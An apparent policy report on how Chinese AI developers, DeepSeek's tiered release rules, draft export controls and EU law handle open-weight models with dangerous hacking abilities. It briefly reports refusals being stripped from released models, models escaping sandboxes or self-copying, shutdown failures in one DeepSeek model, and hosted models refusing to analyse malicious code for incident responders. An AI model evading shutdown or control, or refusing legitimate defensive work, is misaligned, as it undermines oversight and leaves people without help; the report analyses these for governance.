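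By July, the Commerce Ministry was considering firmer measures. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models, up to a ban on public release.

On 16 October, China's Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) divides the additions into 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions that require a licence. The ministries gave the public a month to comment but required companies to start registering any covered export immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim registration in earlier revisions of the list.

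The proposal reaches AI models in two main ways, as Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, summarises it. It would ban the export of AI with powerful hacking abilities, such as a high success rate in writing and running malicious code, escaping a sandbox or copying itself. And it would require a licence for the weights, code and designs of a frontier model that meets at least one of three conditions:

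- It has two trillion parameters or more.
- Its developer used at least $10^{26}$ calculations to train it, about the level Colville gives for GPT-6 Astra.
- It ranks in the top ten on a Chinese or international leaderboard.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower requirement, under which a model would need a licence only if its developer had also trained it on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or social stability. Colville's reading covers Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on size alone, since both exceed two trillion parameters, but the narrower requirement would cover them only if they were also trained on important data.

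Size, computing power and rank are easy to check, but they don't measure danger. A company can learn that its model needs a licence without testing whether it helps people make a biological weapon. The ban on hacking ability, however, depends on what a model can do, so someone would have to test for it. A small model trained intensively on exploits could therefore fall under the ban without meeting the size condition.

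#### What the draft means for open weights

The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, so it would not affect copies of GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's models. It also promises simpler procedures, including automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. Colville thinks the key question is whether this is extra paperwork or a new means of control. Even with automatic licences, companies could have to tell the government what they are about to release, which would be more notice than anyone got of GLM-5.2.

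It is unclear whether posting weights on a public site is an export. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Offering weights worldwide under an open licence might count as licensing them abroad. Running a covered model on overseas servers counts as an export, though companies that own the servers may qualify for automatic licences.

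The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems and to keep AI under human control. Concordia AI (2026), a Chinese AI-safety organisation, described the controls as "not the end of open weight", and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may grade open models by risk instead of restricting them all. Both readings fit the provision for automatic licences. But the ban on hacking tools has no obvious equivalent for a developer that wants to publish a strong general model that is also good at hacking, as most strong coding models are.

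### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, eight days after the draft. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the simulated environments used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures.

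Comparing two versions of one model is the right design because it separates the effect of the filtering from the other changes between K3 and K3.1 Pro. O'Brien and colleagues made the same comparison for biology at a far smaller scale. Moonshot found that filtering cut the success rate by about a tenth, doubling the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%. By Moonshot's measure, the filtered model is still better at hacking than K3.

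Moonshot's test may also be too easy to show the effect of the filtering accurately. The unreduced model solves nine tasks in ten, so the test is a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks, where an attacker would most want help. K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, which suggests that Moonshot's benchmark is much easier. On harder tasks, the filtering might lower the score by much more than ten points, or by almost nothing. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the result.

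Moonshot's figures also don't cover what happens when someone downloads the model and trains it on the removed data. Moonshot deliberately kept the programming skill that hacking depends on, and GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability through further training on an existing base. A group with suitable training environments could attempt the same with K3.1 Pro. The obvious next test is to give the filtered model some cyber training and record how much it needs to reach 90.5%.

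FAR.AI showed that a few lines of text can remove K3.1 Pro's refusals, so the missing ability is the only protection a serious attacker would have to work around.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim still permits open models to match the best closed model. Suppose the best closed model completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks and the best open one completes 40%. A new open model that completed 75% would nearly double the share of tasks downloaders could complete, yet it would be consistent with Moonshot's aim because the closed model would remain ahead.

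Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. This would give outsiders about eleven days with the hosted model before the weights came out, as they had with K3 in July. Later in November, Ding and Anderson described K3.1 Pro's reduced hacking ability but did not mention whether Moonshot had met the date.

### Tencent and Alibaba in November

Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, according to Ding and Anderson. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong that the cyber ability of models, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Ding and Anderson describe a reduction only in hacking and give no before-and-after score, so the reduction could be larger than Moonshot's or too small to notice.

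Alibaba went furthest in one sense, releasing the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without weights. It therefore keeps the controls over the full version that a developer has when it hosts its own model. Ding and Anderson also list Alibaba among the developers whose recent models have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones.

One closed flagship is weak evidence that Alibaba is abandoning open releases of Qwen, one of the most downloaded families of open models in the world. Alibaba had already switched between closed and open releases, since the newsletter AI Under Heaven noted in July that Qwen-3.7 was closed and that Alibaba had just announced Qwen-3.8 as open. A company can also have commercial reasons for keeping its best model to itself, and withholding weights does not produce any test results.

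Xiaojian Li, founder of Fangcun AI, which tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, told Bloomberg that removing offensive hacking material from training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". He added that no current method can completely remove a model's risk. His comments also apply to Alibaba's choice.

### DeepSeek's three levels

A year earlier, DeepSeek had no public safety framework, and neither did Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud an F in that category. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. A DeepSeek document explained in general terms how its models work and mentioned safety evaluations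 and red-teaming, but it gave no rule for deciding when to release a model.

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported that DeepSeek had posted such rules in the transparency section of its website, as a summary of its policy on managing systemic risk. DeepSeek defines "systemic" or "frontier" risk as the risk of severe consequences from powerful abilities that have both civilian and harmful uses. It sorts each model into one of three levels.

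| Level | The model's ability | Before release | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest current open-weight model on comparable benchmarks | No special step listed | Allowed |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation and explicit approval | Allowed after tests without guardrails; DeepSeek must consider a staged release |
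| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis | Forbidden unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient safety margin and has completed its internal records |

A red-line analysis assesses how close the model's remaining risk is to a level the company treats as unacceptable. At L3, the weights stay private by default, and people who want to publish them have to prove that the risk is far enough below that level. The American agency NTIA had taken the opposite default in 2024. The rule is also strict for DeepSeek, whose system card for V3.2 a year earlier did not mention safety testing.

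#### How DeepSeek would measure the frontier

DeepSeek's levels depend on how a model compares with other models. The policies METR reviewed mostly rely on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and commit the developer to testing whether a model is approaching them. DeepSeek's rules require an assessment of a model's dangers only if it performs well in general. The comparison takes little work, and outsiders can repeat much of it using public benchmarks, but applying the levels to DeepSeek's own models shows several weaknesses in this approach.

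| Model | Its standing at release | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | Level with OpenAI's o1, by DeepSeek's account | L3, if o1 counted as the frontier |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | At or near the top of the open models; two months behind the best closed models by DeepSeek's figures and eight by CAISI's | L2, or L1 if an open rival was stronger |
| V4.1 Flash, October 2026 | Came after Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were probably stronger | Probably L1 |

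R1 would have been the hardest case, because the new rules would have required proof of a safety margin before DeepSeek published the weights. That requirement is a large change in the company's stated standards. But R1 was poor at hacking, so a rule based on general benchmarks would have been stricter than its hacking ability warranted.

The reverse error is more worrying, because a model can trail its rivals in general and still lead them in one dangerous skill, particularly if its developer has trained it hard in that skill. Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than in general, and another model could be much stronger at hacking than in general. ITHome's account includes no separate comparison for hacking or biology.

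If V4.1 Flash was L1, DeepSeek's policy would not have required a red-line analysis of it, despite its wide use and the shutdown failures that Fangcun found. The same applies to whichever DeepSeek models the attackers used in autumn 2026, since a model does not qualify as L2 by being cheap and compliant.

The L1 threshold also rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model. If the strongest open model scores 60 on an agreed set of benchmarks and DeepSeek's new model scores 61, DeepSeek must do the red-line analysis, mitigate the risks, get approval and test without guardrails. If a competitor then publishes a model the following week that scores 63, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1, where none of these steps is required. The ratchet objection therefore applies to DeepSeek's rules too. Tse and colleagues' absolute red lines cover every release, while DeepSeek checks red lines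 only from L2 upwards.

The border between L2 and L3 depends on which benchmarks DeepSeek picks and how it combines them. CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of where V4-Pro stood differed by six months. For a model nearer the frontier, a gap that large could determine whether the weights stay private.

#### What "without guardrails" might involve

DeepSeek's promise to test L2 models without guardrails is the most welcome part of the policy for open weights, but testing "without guardrails" could involve very different amounts of work. DeepSeek could just switch off its service filter and repeat the refusal tests in its *Nature* paper. It could go further by training the refusals away and then testing what the model can do in biology and hacking. The most thorough option would add malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

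For L3, the highest-stakes level, ITHome's account does not separately list the tests run without guardrails. They may be implied, because DeepSeek could hardly prove a safety margin for public weights without them.

#### Who decides, and who would notice a breach

An L2 release needs explicit approval, but the rules, as ITHome reports them, do not specify who gives it. The approver could be a safety committee with the power to refuse or the executive who wants the launch. At L3, DeepSeek must judge the margin sufficient and keep an internal record. No outside body takes part at any level. OpenAI also made its decision on gpt-oss internally, but outsiders reviewed its method.

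The reported rules also don't require developers to publish results. DeepSeek could follow all of them for a year and test each model thoroughly without adding to SemiAnalysis's count of 31.

That makes a breach hard to see. The clearest breach would be publishing the weights of a model that outsiders rank at the global frontier, with no proof of a safety margin. Outsiders could see the weights and the ranking, but the proof would be in DeepSeek's files, and DeepSeek could reply that its own benchmarks put the model at L2. Outsiders also couldn't see whether DeepSeek had skipped the guardrail-free tests at L2. And since DeepSeek only has to consider a staged release, publishing everything on the first day would not break that rule unless someone could show that DeepSeek never considered staging.

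A regulator with access to the internal records could catch such breaches, and an employee willing to talk could reveal them. Anyone else could detect them only if DeepSeek disclosed more. With each release, it could state the level it assigned, the benchmarks behind that choice, the tests it ran without guardrails and who approved the result. This would take about a page and would not require publishing hazardous detail.

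## Whether open release weakens the incentive to adopt safeguards

DeepSeek could break most of its new release rules without outsiders noticing, so the rules will last only if the company has its own reasons to keep them. 刘 (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it remains to be seen whether companies will honour such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Critics of open release think publishing weights makes the conflict worse, because a developer that gives its model away has less to lose from misuse. Others think a developer has more reason to check a model it can't take back.

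### Why a developer might not bother

Suppose a criminal group uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital. The hospital pays for the repairs and its patients wait for treatment, while the developer loses nothing unless someone links the attack to its model and holds it responsible. Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision, here the decision to release the model, an externality. Hosted models create the same problem, but a company that runs one can keep records of customers' activity, which investigators can request.

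The developer of an open model usually can't see misuse of it. If the hackers whom CrowdStrike reported on in October 2026 were running their own copy of a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek had no logs to check. A company in that position avoids blame, but it also lacks evidence that might persuade its managers to spend more on safeguards for the next model.

Users can also remove the safeguards a developer adds. Refusal training costs money and annoys some legitimate customers, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it isn't worth doing if hostile users will remove the refusals anyway.

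Users reward capability. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. Kimi K3 took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China. Testing for dangerous capabilities does not improve a model's position in either ranking. Some customers also have good reasons to prefer looser safeguards. Hall reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the July break-in because the American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

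### Why a developer might take more care

A company that publishes weights gets only one attempt, which was one of Sam Altman's reasons for postponing gpt-oss.

Anyone can also test published weights and announce the result. Cisco spent less than $50 showing that R1's refusals were easy to bypass. Researchers testing closed models depend more on the companies' goodwill. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says that some providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get.

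DeepSeek's record suggests that bad publicity alone has limited effect. R1 was hugely popular despite Cisco's result, and the system card for V3.2 still didn't mention safety testing.

Governments have more influence over developers than bad publicity does, because they can make testing a condition of doing business in their market. A company that ignores criticism in the press may still care about losing European customers.

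### The developer's calculation

Both arguments fit into one inequality. A developer that considers only its own interest will adopt a safeguard if

$$sH + M > C.$$

$H$ is the harm that the safeguard prevents, whoever would have suffered it. $s$ is the share of that harm that the developer would have borne through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. $M$ is the value of the market access the developer gains by adopting the safeguard, and $C$ is the cost in testing, delay and lost capability. A dangerous-capability test counts as a safeguard here if a bad result could stop or change the release.

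In an invented example, with all amounts in the same units of money, a safeguard costs the developer $C = 10$ and prevents harm of $H = 100$, of which the developer would bear a share $s = 0.05$. Market access does not depend on the safeguard, so $M = 0$. The developer would save $0.05 \times 100 = 5$ and pay 10, so it doesn't adopt the safeguard, although doing so would leave the world 90 better off. If a government makes market access worth 8 conditional on the safeguard, the developer's benefit rises to 13 and it adopts the safeguard. Any $M$ above 5 would be enough, as would liability rules that raised $s$ above 0.10 with no market condition.

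The first two rows of the table repeat these cases. The other two vary the harm avoided, because open release can raise or lower it.

| Case | $sH$ | $M$ | $C$ | Does the developer adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard avoids harm of 100, no market condition | 5 | 0 | 10 | No |
| The same safeguard, with market access at stake | 5 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Refusal training that most hostile users remove, so it avoids harm of only 20 | 1 | 8 | 10 | No |
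| Test that could stop a release nobody can reverse, so it avoids harm of 300 | 15 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

Open release makes refusal training less worthwhile and pre-release testing more worthwhile, so whether it weakens the incentive to adopt safety measures depends on the measure.

A developer's incentive to test depends on both the size of the possible harm and the share of it the developer bears. If a developer that hosts its model bears 15% of a possible harm of 100, and one that releases its weights bears 5% of a possible harm of 300, both have 15 at stake. Open release weakens the incentive to test only if it reduces the developer's share by a larger factor than it increases the harm. Nobody has measured either factor for a real model. The share is probably very small for most open releases, since no court or regulator is known to have made a developer pay for what someone did with downloaded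 weights.

The cost $C$ also includes the risk of finding a dangerous ability, which would force the developer to delay the release, cancel it or publish knowing that the model is dangerous. A developer that does not test avoids that choice and can truthfully say that it knew of no problem. This is a reason to skip even a free test, and it applies to closed models too.

### Open and closed releases compared

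Missing results do not match the divide between open and closed models as closely as they would if open release were the main cause. The table sorts well-known releases by what their developers published about dangerous capabilities.

| Weights | Specific results at release | Late, partial or without figures | No results at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 | Llama 4, Inkling, GLM-5.3 (hacking only) | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
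| Closed | o1, Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | GPT-4.1 |

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing that first version as experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and fuller results after that. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later. All three companies kept the weights private, so openness can't explain these gaps. They could still add a filter or restrict access after release, so a late report matters less than it would for an open model.

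These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so comparisons within one company are more informative than the number in each cell. OpenAI published much more about gpt-oss than about GPT-4.1, as would be expected from the irreversibility argument, although it also considered GPT-4.1 less advanced than its best models. Meta published less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3.1, and Z.ai published more about GLM-5.3 than about GLM-5.2. Both companies released the weights each time, so something other than open release must explain these differences.

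The developer's country fits the pattern better than openness does. The four open models without results are all Chinese, while the American developers in the table published at least a conclusion about their open models. SemiAnalysis's low count covered both open and closed Chinese models, which suggests that Chinese companies publish little either way, but nobody has counted the two groups separately. Country may also be a proxy for other factors, such as whether journalists and former employees complain when a report is missing.

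Firm size explains very little about which developers published test results, since Google could have afforded a report on release day and Thinking Machines, a start-up, published an account of its tests with its first model. Law can't explain the differences among the 2025 releases either, because no government was yet enforcing a duty to publish such results. As *Beyond the Binary* describes, one company could therefore judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another published a similar one with minimal evaluation.

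The table also measures publication, which is only a rough sign of whether a company adopted safeguards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss extensively but released it with refusals that users could remove. Another company could filter its training data well and publish nothing.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do a wide range of tasks. The "provider" is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model for download or through an API counts as putting it on the market. The rules also cover companies based outside the EU.

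The EU exempts providers of open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model and appointing an EU representative. They must still publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use under a free licence. The Commission's guidelines, cited by the law firm Slaughter and May, rule out licences that allow only non-commercial use or cap the number of users, among other restrictions. DeepSeek's MIT licence would qualify, but Llama's would not, because it requires very large companies to ask Meta for permission.

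The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", as the text of the law in the European Commission's *Article 53* makes clear. The EU presumes such risk if a developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train the model, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers of these models, open or closed, must:

- evaluate them, which includes adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
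- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission decides.

The threshold of $10^{25}$ calculations may miss important models. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ calculations a second in the number format normally used for training, so even at full speed the total would be about $7.5 \times 10^{24}$, three-quarters of the threshold. Unless the Commission designated gpt-oss, the law would not have required the tests that made it the best-documented open release.

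The rules also do little about people who modify a model, because they become providers only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. For gpt-oss, that threshold is about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.75 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Someone could remove the model's refusals and train it on hacking for far less.

A provider can meet all of these duties without publishing any dangerous-capability results. It must document its adversarial testing, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can demand the documents, but outside readers have no general right to see them. The law could therefore lead to much more testing while adding little to the public record.

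#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period therefore covers DeepSeek's R1, but not its V4-Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The AI Office can run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that.

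The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of very advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests. A request doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

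These powers raise $M$ in the inequality by different amounts for different companies. A developer that sells API access or cloud services in Europe has revenue to protect. One that posts weights online and earns nothing in Europe has little to lose except a fine, which European authorities may find hard to collect abroad. The Commission could have the official download removed, and European companies would probably stop offering the model. But existing copies would survive, so the threat works best before release.

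#### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring publication. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and imposes its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. The Chinese legal newsletter Internet Law Review (2026) notes that the computation used to retrain a model counts towards the total, and that the central disclosure duties begin at deployment. The law does not exempt open-weight models, but most fall below its threshold, and California would have difficulty enforcing it against a company with no business there.

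New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of the releases discussed here. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents quickly.

China's 2023 Interim Measures apply to services built on both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* finds that they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. A Chinese developer can comply with them without knowing how well its model can hack. The draft export controls of October 2026 would go further if Beijing adopts them.

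### Why Chinese developers changed course

Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek all became more cautious between August and December 2026. Several of them had published weights for years without taking similar precautions, so openness alone can't explain the change. Something else must have given them more reason for caution.

Greater capability may strengthen a developer's incentive to adopt safeguards. When a model can find and exploit real software flaws, a safeguard prevents more harm, including harm to the developer itself. Z.ai gave this reason for holding back GLM-5.3's weights.

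State pressure grew in the same months, beginning with the Commerce Ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models. Beijing also sent the opposite signal on 17 July, when Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, though he also warned about the pace of AI's advance.

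The European requests can't have prompted Z.ai's delay, which it announced on 14 August, before they went out. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft export controls, but it must have removed the hacking data from the training text earlier, so the controls can't have prompted the removal. The ministry's discussions in July could have influenced both companies, although Moonshot wasn't among the companies named.

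DeepSeek's policy contains the best evidence of a legal motive. According to 刘, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Commission names all four among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and the policy's title uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk". DeepSeek may have borrowed the wording without worrying about enforcement, but the policy closely resembles what a company would write if it expected questions from EU regulators.

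Liu's account also answers some doubts about the policy. DeepSeek ranks a model separately in each of the four fields, so a generally weak model that is strong at hacking could still face strict treatment. Every model that DeepSeek intends to publish must undergo tests in all four fields without the service's guardrails. An internal committee of at least seven people, who may invite outside experts, must approve the weights of models at the two higher levels.

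Rising capability and official pressure probably worked together, and the public record isn't good enough to separate their effects. It would help to know how the same companies handle a model that is strong at hacking but that no government has asked about.

### Closing the weights instead

A developer under pressure can instead keep the weights and sell access, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship Qwen model. A company keeps the usual controls over a model it hosts, but nothing obliges it to find out what the model can do, as the closed releases of 2025 showed.

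A law's conditions for market access determine whether it encourages developers to test their models or only to close the weights. In the earlier example, if an untested open release is worth 0 to the developer and market access is worth 8, an open release with the safeguard is worth $5 + 8 - 10 = 3$. Suppose that closing the weights without testing avoids harm of 60, through filters and monitoring, and that the lost popularity outweighs the extra sales by 2. Without market access, that option is worth $0.05 \times 60 - 2 = 1$. If the law requires tests of both open and closed models, the developer therefore prefers to test and publish the weights.

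Now suppose the law requires tests only for open models. A developer that keeps its model closed gets market access without paying for tests, so closing is worth 9. It therefore keeps the weights private and runs no tests. Outsiders can't examine the model, and nobody learns whether it is dangerous.

A vague threat against open models would also weaken the incentive to adopt safeguards. Dean Ball, who directs strategic futures at OpenAI, argued in July that open models become ungovernable once released, but he opposed a ban on Chinese ones. LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* quotes his suggestion that agencies could instead issue informal guidance that creates enough regulatory risk for companies to back away. Such guidance would make open models less attractive whether or not their developers had tested them. The European rules avoid this problem for models with systemic risk, because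 they impose the same duties whether or not the weights are public.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3 appeared, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions on open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the text and lists the signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and Hugging Face. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, the number of signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 in two weeks. OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not.

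The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that a broad community can find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They add that relying on a few closed providers would mean that a failure at one could affect everyone.

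Good evidence supports the defensive argument. An open model helped Hugging Face after hosted models refused. A company under attack can't spend a week applying for special access to a hosted model. The signatories include Cisco, which had exposed R1's weak refusals, and CrowdStrike, which later documented attacks using a DeepSeek model. Both see a lot of misuse, so their support deserves some weight, although they also sell defensive products.

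The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. The owner of a web server installs a security fix because it protects the owner. A fix to a model's refusals protects other people from the person running the model, who may prefer to keep the faulty version. So although outside testers can find weaknesses in open models quickly, as they did with GLM-5.2, their discoveries mostly benefit the next release.

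The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A company hosting a model could wait until a harm is demonstrated and then act, but for an open model, acting then is too late unless the harm is demonstrated in a test before release.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale copying of models through their outputs, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would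 be exempt from testing.

Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customers' control of their data, but disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. This is plausible but unproven, and Amodei says that testing should settle it. Hacking may well be different, since a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours, so neither side should generalise from one field.

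Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that open models can increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. *Cui Bono* observes that Anthropic's proposals match its commercial position, since chip controls and action against copying protect its investment in training. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the proposals defensible in principle. A testing requirement could also burden small rivals more than Anthropic. However, the proposed exemption would cover many of them, and a basic test of an altered model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

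The two sides disagree less about testing than their argument in the press suggested. If open models help defenders, that is a reason to release them, but not to skip testing. The signatories themselves ask the government to invest in shared evaluation tools, which would lower $C$ for every developer. A hospital gains almost as much from a model released two weeks later, after testing, and a test that finds a serious danger could prevent an irreversible release.

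In Hall's article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects that restrictions on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious users elsewhere from getting comparable models. In the inequality, this reduces the harm that any one developer can avoid. If a rival will publish an equally dangerous untested model next month, careful testing by the first developer delays the risk by one month. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including in China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China also has an interest in it.

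### Rules that tighten as models improve

Several groups have proposed rules that would restrict the publication of weights according to how dangerous a model is. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, recommends that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Evaluators such as national AI institutes would set the thresholds, and governments would enforce them. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the signatories of the July letter would put it on those who want restrictions.

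The proposals sort models differently. Amodei would require tests for models above a single capability threshold. Tse and colleagues and DeepSeek mainly compare a new model with existing ones. The EU uses training computation, which a developer can calculate before finishing the model but which is a weak indicator of any particular danger. Thinking Machines would widen access in stages.

A sensible rule would probably combine these criteria. Computation or general ability could determine who has to run the cheap tests, and the results could determine who has to pay for specialists and trials with people. A model would pass or fail on its absolute level of danger, regardless of what rivals had already published. Under the same rule, testers would examine open models with their refusals removed and closed models as attackers could realistically use them.

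It would also require developers to publish a summary of the results when they release the weights. Publication raises $s$ as well as $M$, because victims, customers and insurers could then see what each company had been warned about. Hazardous details could go only to the regulator.

Incentives to adopt safeguards work only if someone outside the company can block a release. UK AISI and CAISI could not block Kimi K3. The European Commission can block a release in the EU, but the developer could still post the same weights for the rest of the world.
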